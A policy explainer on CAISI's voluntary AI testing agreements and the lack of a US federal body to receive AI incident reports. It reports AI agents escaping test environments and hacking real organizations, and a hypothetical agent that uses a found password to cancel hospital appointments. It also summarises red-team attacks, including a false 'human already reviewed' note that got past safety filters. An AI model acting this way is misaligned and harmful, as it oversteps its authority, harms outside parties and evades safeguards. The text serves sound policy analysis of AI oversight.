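# CAISI's voluntary AI testing agreements and the missing federal recipient for AI incident reports

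## What is CAISI, and what would a national recipient of AI incident reports do?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small United States government office that tests advanced AI models and helps industry write voluntary standards for them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement methods and voluntary standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration recast it as CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. According to its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is industry's main government contact for testing, makes voluntary agreements with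 developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The page does not list receiving accident reports among the office's tasks.

A standards body publishes methods that companies adopt voluntarily, because the methods are useful or because their customers insist. A regulator can require companies to comply. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. ABC News contrasted this with AI testing in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI can do the testing but cannot set mandatory standards. An emergency responder doesn't need the power to make rules, but it does need people on duty at night who can take a call and send help.

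The United States has no single public body that developers must report to when their AI systems misbehave. No federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. CAISI is an obvious candidate to receive AI incident reports for the whole country because it already knows the models and the people who build them. But it is a standards body without enforcement powers, reporting rules or operational staff, so it is unclear whether it could do the job.

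### Findings, vulnerabilities, incidents and near-misses

People often confuse four kinds of information about AI risk. An invented company, Larkfield, can illustrate each. It sells hospitals an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and act on its own) for office work.

Testing a model before release shows what it could do. Evaluators give Larkfield's unreleased model a copy of a common hospital router, and the model breaks in on six of ten tries. Nobody outside the laboratory has used the model yet, and Larkfield can still retrain it or hold it back. CAISI specializes in this kind of testing. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced such evaluations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

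A software vulnerability is a flaw in a system, whether or not anyone has exploited it. For example, a researcher notices that anyone who guesses the right web address can read the agent's stored conversations. She tells Larkfield, and its engineers fix the flaw. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, call such flaws "issues" and distinguish them from incidents, which are events. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, whereas a model misbehaves with some probability, which is harder to remove.

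An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operator did not intend or authorise. For example, a clinic asks Larkfield's agent to tidy its calendar. The agent finds a password in an old email, uses it to open the appointment system of the hospital next door, and cancels forty appointments.

A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, the agent might find the same password and write out a plan for using it, but run out of time in the session. Near-misses are far more common than disasters, at least in medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Their review also includes an estimate that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency that receives reports only of serious harm therefore has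 few cases to learn from.

Definitions of an incident and a near-miss differ. Suppose the agent does try the password, but the hospital changed it yesterday. Wei and Heim classify events by their effects, so for them this is a near-miss. It would probably be an incident under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that receives cyber incident reports. The guide's criterion is that an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's controls, even if they affected no outsider. A law that covered only harm would not require anyone to report the failed login.

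Attacks on AI systems complicate matters further. If a thief copies Larkfield's model, the AI system is the target, and the event looks much like any other computer crime. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop, set out separate lines of work on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction. Both were plans for written guidance, and neither would have put NIST staff on call.

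### A duty to report and a mandate to receive

A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell a public body about an incident. An intake mandate makes a named agency legally responsible for receiving and handling the reports. The European Union has both. Fischer and Presta explain that, under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and that the EU's AI Office is responsible for receiving the reports.

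A system for receiving reports and a duty to report can each exist without the other. Since 1975, the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States has taken voluntary reports of hazards and mistakes from pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has the space agency NASA run the system. NASA has no power over airlines. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports.

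In cybersecurity, a federal agency began taking incident reports before the duty to report came into force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once a final rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) said the rule would be finalized that September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still awaiting White House review in November. CISA already had a working reporting form by then and had just expanded it.

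A duty without intake is easy to invent. Congress orders developers to inform "the federal government" of every serious incident within three days and names no office, so Larkfield's lawyer has an obligation and no address. Something close to this happened in October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Only some days later, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, did it put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so. (Whether the statement bound anyone in law is a separate matter.)

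Voluntary reporting depends on companies' goodwill, and aviation's record may make it look more effective than it is. When the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. If there is no obvious recipient, even a company that wants to report an incident has to guess where to send the report. After one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company notified the government through a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta.

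### The five jobs of a recipient

The recipient is the public body to which incident reports go. Its work divides into five jobs:

1. Intake: taking in the report, recording it and asking for whatever is missing.
2. Triage: judging how urgent it is.
3. Routing: passing it to the agency able to act on it.
4. Response: containing the damage and helping the people affected to recover.
5. Learning: comparing reports as they accumulate, and telling others what they have in common.

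In another hypothetical case at Larkfield, engineers discover at six on a Friday evening that an agent has left its test environment. The agent used a password from a public code archive to enter the servers of a firm that makes control software for waterworks. The engineers have stopped the agent but don't know what it changed, and they file a report.

Intake means having someone on duty to read a report when it arrives, even on a Friday evening. The duty officer logs the time and asks for the details the engineers left out: which model was involved, which accounts it used and whether other copies are still running. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this job for ecological damage, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, so a caller needs only one point of contact.

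The analyst then decides whether the report can wait until Monday. The agent has stopped, which makes the report less urgent. But the software firm's customers supply drinking water, and thousands of businesses use the same model, so the analyst decides to handle this report first. A good form speeds up this decision. CISA changed its own form in November 2026 to help analysts rank reports and notice attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

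To route the report, the officer needs to know what each agency can do. She sends the technical details to CISA, whose staff work with infrastructure operators, and alerts the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water. She also sends a copy to CAISI, where evaluators can test whether the model will do the same thing again. The National Response Center works similarly, passing reports of rail accidents to the railroad regulator and reports of spills to the environmental regulator.

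By Saturday morning the response is under way. CISA staff are helping the software firm cancel passwords and check its code, and the waterworks have received a warning. A report doesn't automatically lead to this help. A recipient could handle Larkfield's report flawlessly up to this point and still leave the software firm without any. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), made this point in its slides for NIST's workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). FMF described reporting as a one-way notice after the event and response as joint work in real time, and it warned against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the capacity to respond. The distinction holds, although FMF's members have an interest in drawing it because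 they would be subject to the mandate.

Learning from the reports takes months. The following spring, an analyst reviews the year's reports and finds four more agents that picked up passwords from public code, three of them in near-misses at other companies. No single developer could have seen the pattern. The recipient publishes a warning without names, and CAISI builds a test for the behaviour. Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, goes further and recommends following up on whether developers have made the repairs they planned.

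One agency does not have to do all five jobs. The National Response Center leaves much of the response to others, and NASA's aviation system exists mainly for learning. The jobs also require different staff, since intake and response need people at all hours, while learning needs analysts who understand the models and have time to read the reports.

### The six elements of a reporting rule

What reaches the recipient depends on the rule that governs reporting. Wei and Heim compare whole reporting systems along seven dimensions, from the policy goal to the actions that follow a report. For reading a single rule, six elements are enough:

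- Trigger: which events must a developer report? Under California's law, SB 53, the trigger is a "critical safety incident". Fischer and Presta call the definition narrow and conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Companies also make use of gaps. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and firms then stayed silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key too.
- Deadline: how soon, and counting from when? California allows 15 days, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. A clock that starts at discovery does nothing about a company that is slow to discover.
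- Content: what must the report contain? Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice for severe incidents, with details to follow once the developer has investigated. Vague demands invite evasion. When the car-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents it wanted, manufacturers replied in misleading language and denied that the defects concerned safety.
- Recipient: who gets the report? In the EU rule for the most powerful models, it is the AI Office.
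- Protection for the reporter: can anyone use the report against the person or company that sent it? A candid account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer points out. NASA removes identifying details from aviation reports, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them to punish anyone. GovAI proposes trying out a "safe harbor", a legal shield for developers who report early and frankly.
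- Consequence of silence: what happens to a developer that reports late, badly or not at all? It might be a fine, an investigation or nothing. The AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it judged the company's report insufficient. The White House named no penalty when it called for disclosure in October 2026.

The elements can conflict with one another. Requiring a full report on a very short deadline leads to guesswork, which is the case for reporting in stages. Penalties help enforce a mandatory rule, but Wei and Heim argue that the prospect of fines can also deter people from volunteering what they know. They found in their review that systems designed for both punishment and learning are rare, and they suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two separate systems.

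## How did the AI Safety Institute become CAISI, and what changed?

CAISI's tasks come from a press statement that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued in June 2025, when he recast the AI Safety Institute. The office still works from the same list of tasks under its 2026 name. Congress had no part in writing the list. This matters for incident reports because a Secretary could add or remove duties with another announcement.

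### From the 2023 order to the 2025 statement

The institute grew out of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The first of the order's eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which Biden said required reliable and standardized evaluations.

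The Biden administration announced the institute that same year and put it inside NIST. The institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff examine new models and suggest improvements before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, a repost of a June 2025 news report. In early 2025 it released draft guidelines for managing AI risks, including someone using a model to create biological weapons.

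Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* replaced it and directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. The new order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), also made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The revocation removed the institute's policy basis but didn't close it, and the institute kept its name for another four months.

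Dropping the word "safety" seems to have been a late decision. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the office would likely take that name, and that an early draft press release left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Two days earlier, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had described the office as a place to find out whether a model was safe and added that "we're not going to regulate it".

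Lutnick announced the final name on June 3. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, fairly called the language somewhat contradictory. The office stayed inside NIST.

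### The old tasks and the new ones

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old institute as focused on defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them. Lutnick gave CAISI a general role as industry's main contact in the government, with six tasks under it. The table compares the main tasks with the institute's earlier work.

| Area | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
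|---|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Early access under voluntary memorandums with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Guidance | Defining risks and advising on how to reduce them | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, but centered on security |
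| Contact with industry | Agreements with individual companies | Primary government contact for testing and joint research | Added |
| Foreign AI systems | Outside its main focus | Comparing American and adversary systems, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, looking for backdoors | Added |
| Work abroad | Part of an international effort to develop best practices | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; American dominance of AI standards | Redirected |

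National-security testing was less new than the statement suggested, since the old institute's draft guidelines already covered biological weapons. CAISI dropped the institute's wider concern with AI risk. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which mainly involve what a person could do with a model. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a different kind of problem, but the statement's wording could still cover it, and by the autumn of 2026 the risk was no longer speculative.

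Lutnick also told CAISI to coordinate with other parts of the government, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, to develop evaluation methods and carry out assessments. A recipient of incident reports would need contacts like these to route the reports, but Lutnick said nothing about passing on news of an accident.

### A new name or a new purpose?

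Observers disagreed from the start about how much had changed. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The draft press release that Axios described supports this reading. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued instead that the renaming marked a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

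CAISI's later work gives some support to each side. The testing agreements continued, with three more developers joining in May 2026. International cooperation also continued, despite the combative wording of CAISI's international task. NIST lists joint work between CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a set of key practices from an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The old institute could have published, with few changes, CAISI's draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra help a model gives someone with a task. CAISI is seeking comments on the draft until February 2027.

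Other work fits the new list better. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also agreed to work with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. This work is useful, but it serves competition with China and AI adoption more than it serves a general inquiry into what can go wrong.

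Carvao's point about public accountability has held up best. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the office had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. The office has continued to publish guidance, but the halt in publishing test results is a worrying precedent for an office that might one day hold companies' incident reports and have to tell everyone else what those reports have in common.

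CAISI's position as the main point of contact has also weakened. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the offices that the three lead agencies must consult. The order didn't take a task away from CAISI, because Lutnick had only given it the lead on unclassified evaluations. But a developer whose new model has dangerous hacking capabilities can now go to other agencies that have more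 authority over the result than CAISI does.

On balance, the testing work continued but its purpose changed. MacKenzie's reading better describes what CAISI's evaluators do with an American company's model, while Carvao's better describes which questions the office takes up and how much the public hears about the answers.

### The 2026 renaming

The second name change had much less to do with the office. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had tried out the term at the United Nations and then put it to a vote on his social network. It beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI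 ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

By October 16 the name CAISSI was on the incident guide that the office wrote with the NSA and CISA. Commerce therefore seems to have renamed the office to comply with the order, within about two and a half weeks of it. The new name also rearranges the words of the old one instead of only replacing "AI" with "SI". The NSA contributed to the guide through its own Super Intelligence Security Center. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

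The order changed little in law. In *AI by any other name?*, the attorney Dickey explained that "super intelligence" covers whatever the federal statute defines as artificial intelligence, and that agencies don't have to rewrite existing contracts. Testing agreements that developers signed with "CAISI" should therefore be unaffected. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition to Congress and say whether it should replace the one in the statute.

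The tasks also stayed the same. NIST publishes Lutnick's six items almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI" and a named laboratory with "NIST staff". Nobody had added to the list, even after AI agents escaped over the summer.

### What the AI Action Plan assigned on incident response

The closest CAISI has come to an assignment on incidents is in the AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025 in response to Trump's January order. Under the heading "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response", the AI Action Plan says that AI systems in critical services will sometimes fail, that the government should prepare, and that public and private incident responders should add AI to their existing procedures. It tells NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and best practices for response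 teams cover AI, a task NIST quoted in its workshop slides. The task also covers the teams' technical capabilities, such as "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to the scene.

The plan also called for changes to CISA's playbooks for handling cyber incidents, and it asked the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. All of this is preparation for responding to incidents. The plan did not assign NIST to receive incident reports, and the task it did give NIST is normal work for a standards body.

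Delivery on the plan was slow at first. NIST held its workshop on AI incident management on May 14, 2026, almost ten months after the plan, and more than 400 people took part. Much of the discussion was about whether existing guidance was enough. NIST has published a general guide to handling cyber incidents since 2004 and last revised it in 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) reviews how AI might make the guide harder to apply. Attackers can target an AI system, but they can also use one, for example to write more convincing phishing messages.

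Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The joint guide followed in October. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the government's most detailed advice so far on securing test environments. In the guide, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They advise developers to restrict an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They do not count it as a "control incident" when an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because the agent has acted on instructions.

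The ninth practice, "Notify Government", is the closest thing to a reporting rule that CAISI has helped write, and like the other nine it is voluntary.

On November 2, NIST published its report on the workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The remaining work it listed included updating the general incident guide, improving how organizations share information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Just over fifteen months after the plan, NIST had delivered a good set of best practices for developers but had not yet revised its main guide. The fly-away kits were neither among the ten practices nor on the November list of remaining work.

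### What CAISI rests on in law

NIST's clearest authority over AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress enacted on January 1, 2021, as part of a much larger law. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that the act added a section on AI, 278h-1, to the laws governing NIST. That section directs NIST to support the development of AI standards and guidelines and to produce a voluntary risk-management framework for companies. NIST's older, more general powers are similar. They allow it to measure things, do research, publish methods and make agreements with willing companies.

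The 2020 act predates the AI Safety Institute by almost three years, so it does not mention the institute or CAISI. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law establishing the office. Its legal existence therefore depends on how the Commerce Department chooses to organize work that NIST is already authorized to do. That is why a Secretary could replace the institute's name and tasks in a single statement, and a later Secretary could do so again.

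A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and Congress has not given NIST the power to demand information from AI companies or fine them for withholding it. The president can't grant these powers by executive order, because an order can direct how agencies use their existing powers but can't create new ones over private companies. Trump did not try to do so in his June 2026 order, and he specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing them.

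A standards body can have such powers. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST investigates serious building failures and can subpoena witnesses and documents for those investigations. Congress passed that law after the collapse of the World Trade Center but has not passed a similar one for AI.

The Commerce Secretary could probably add voluntary incident reporting to CAISI's duties now, since NIST may already accept information that companies choose to share. Congress would have to pass a law to require companies to report, or to reliably prevent regulators and courts from using the reports against the companies that filed them. Until then, CAISI learns only what developers agree to tell it about their models and incidents.

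## What do the voluntary testing agreements require, and do they cover incidents?

CAISI has announced testing agreements with five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Each gives CAISI's evaluators access to new models. NIST has not mentioned in its announcements any duty to tell CAISI when a model causes an incident. The agreements are unpublished, so they may include a clause on incidents. But the first two were not legally binding when the developers signed them, and there is no sign that the later ones are.

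### Who has signed, and what they signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, and Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these were not legally binding. The scope in the table comes from NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* for 2024 and from NIST's later press release for 2026.

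| Announced | Developer | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2024 | OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after public release; joint research on measuring capabilities and safety risks, and on reducing the risks |
| August 29, 2024 | Anthropic | The same |
| May 5, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic (renegotiated) | Revised to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan; no details given |
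| May 5, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Evaluation before release, assessment after release, and research on capabilities and security |
| May 5, 2026 | Microsoft | The same; Microsoft also mentions testing its safeguards |
| May 5, 2026 | xAI | The same as Google DeepMind |

NIST disclosed the renegotiation in half a sentence of its May 2026 press release and did not name the companies. A spokesperson then told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). So the two older agreements are still memorandums of understanding. NIST calls the three newer ones "agreements" and has not said what legal form they take, though it seems unlikely that Google accepted stricter terms than its rivals.

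The revision probably narrowed the agreements' scope. NIST wrote of safety risks across a range of areas in 2024, but mainly of national security in 2026. Microsoft described its own deal slightly more broadly. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the work would help mitigate "national security and large-scale public safety risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. An incident in which an agent cancels forty hospital appointments would not obviously fall into either category.

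In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and its policy team was in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). The administration was pressing the company to submit its latest models. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*). Neither side appears to have announced a signature since then, so a developer can evidently stay out for a long time, though under some pressure to join.

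The public therefore has only a few press releases and some remarks by company officials. On May 11, six days after the announcement, Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had removed its page about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. NIST's version of the announcement remained available, so the public lost no information, but it isn't clear why the department removed a page about a program it had just praised.

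### How a test runs

NIST has described the testing in enough detail to show how a model would be tested. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has grown large enough to train a frontier model and has signed an agreement.

CAISI's work starts before release, when Larkfield gives it access to a new model. NIST has not published a minimum period for this access or a rule about which versions count as a "major new model". In practice, Larkfield has a good deal of influence over what the evaluators see and for how long.

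Larkfield then has to decide how much of the model's safeguards to leave on. Commercial models have safeguards such as training that makes them refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block dangerous answers. If evaluators ask a fully safeguarded model to plan a cyberattack and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards held against that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. According to NIST, developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators can then measure the underlying ability first and test the safeguards separately.

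Some of this work is secret, and the 2026 agreements allow CAISI to test in classified environments. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon requires questions and answers that the government would not want to publish. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes, and its members regularly comment on the results. The taskforce is the closest thing CAISI has to a network for routing urgent news, because it already brings evaluators together with experts on weapons, intelligence and infrastructure. But it exists to discuss tests, and NIST has not described any procedure by which it would pass such news on.

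The findings go back to Larkfield, which decides what to do about them. CAISI can suggest a fix but cannot order one or delay the release. The evaluators may test the model again after it is on sale, because customers use models in ways that nobody tried in the laboratory and companies keep changing their models.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of this kind, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST has not said how many of these evaluations led a developer to change anything.

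Testing a model without its safeguards can itself cause an incident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access with key safeguards off, and the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). If CAISI's own testing caused an incident, CAISI would also need somewhere to report it.

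### Two joint tests

The best evidence that the arrangement works is from September 2025, when NIST (2025) announced that CAISI and the UK institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems. NIST said both companies had made improvements as a result, and the companies described the work in their own blog posts.

OpenAI's post covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for a customer. CAISI's evaluators had early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and they then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that the system's other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker, but the evaluators got around those defenses by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text gives an agent new instructions.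 The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic's post was about the filters the company uses to stop its models from helping with, for example, biological weapons. The company gave the government evaluators several versions of the system, from fully protected to unprotected, along with internal documentation. The evaluators got past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic patched this weakness. They also found a more general way to evade the filters, so Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards.

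Both cases reflect well on cooperation. In the first, outside specialists saw that an ordinary software flaw and a peculiarity of AI agents were much worse together than apart. A conventional security team or a team of AI researchers probably would not have noticed this as quickly. But the companies chose to publish these two cases, so they are probably not typical of the 40.

In both cases, the evaluators also found a vulnerability, not an attack on a customer, and the company learned about it from the government. When an incident happens, the government has to learn about it from the developer.

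### The agreements as a reporting rule

The table sets what is publicly known about the CAISI agreements against the six elements of a reporting rule.

| Element | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | NIST describes access to new models. It mentions no event that would oblige a developer to make contact. | No known trigger |
| Deadline | Nothing | No known deadline |
| Content | The agreements "support information-sharing", but NIST doesn't specify what information | Unknown |
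| Recipient | CAISI receives models, and experts from other agencies may see the results | Exists for tests, not for incidents |
| Protection for the reporter | No published terms on confidentiality or on later use by regulators | Unknown |
| Consequence of silence | The 2024 memorandums were not binding; NIST has announced no penalties in the newer agreements | No known penalty |

The unknown terms of the agreements might well be useful for incident reporting, and a paragraph on incidents would not be very surprising. Companies rarely hand over an unreleased product without a confidentiality clause, so the agreements very likely give some protection to what a developer tells CAISI. "Information-sharing" could include a promise to discuss serious malfunctions. An agreement that covers assessment after release also gives CAISI a reason to ask how a model has been behaving.

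But a company would face no penalty for breaking that promise. A company that has signed a non-binding memorandum can stop cooperating at any time, even if the memorandum specifies a notice period. It can also keep participating and leave something out. If Larkfield's agent broke into another company's servers, and CAISI's evaluators had a call with Larkfield two days later about an unrelated test, the engineers on the call might mention the break-in, especially if they knew the evaluators well. But nothing in NIST's account of the agreements would oblige them to.

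Another problem is that the agreements are about models, while an incident usually depends on a model's surroundings, such as which passwords the agent could find, which network it was on, and who was monitoring it. Better drafting of the existing terms would not solve this mismatch. The Meta model that broke into another company's systems in 2026 got onto the internet because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment, according to Nolan. CAISI could have tested that model thoroughly without learning anything about the contractor's network. An agreement that covered incidents would need to give CAISI information about deployments and test environments, including those that outside firms run.

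Information given to CAISI does not automatically reach the rest of the government, either. In April 2026 CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company had decided against a public release. More than 40 companies and organizations had access to the model, and the NSA was using it. CISA, the agency that would have to help the victims of such a model, did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April 21. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but the agency could not examine the model itself, because each developer decides which government offices get access.

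### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 opened a second voluntary track in June 2026 and put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. CAISI had already been testing unreleased models for some time, so this description understates its work, but it is right about the scale of the new arrangements.

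Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, and the developer agrees to a review of up to 30 days, "trusted partners" get access to the model after the review. The developer and the government choose these partners together and can include operators of critical infrastructure. The access is meant to let the partners strengthen their defenses before attackers have a similar model.

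The government gets the model before the banks and power companies do, as well as before ordinary customers. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the partners may get the model well before the public does.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework setting out the practical terms. On August 3 the White House said that it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Nolan wrote that the companies had agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had not announced any agreements. Both accounts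 can be true if the companies agreed at the meeting but signed nothing.

The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires a classified benchmarking process, which is reasonable because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might also help attackers. But the order does not require the framework itself to be secret. The government could publish the rules on who submits a model, to whom and on what terms without revealing the tests.

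Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, people briefed on the meetings said that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan took this to include the developer's own employees. That would constrain developers, because they commonly use a new model internally months before they sell it.

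Officials also told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch instead of early versions. This makes the test more accurate because officials examine something close to the final product, but it is less helpful for incidents. An unreleased model was partly responsible for the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI's researchers traced the start of the breach to agents that were evaluating such a model in early May. A review in the last month before launch would have come too late to catch it.

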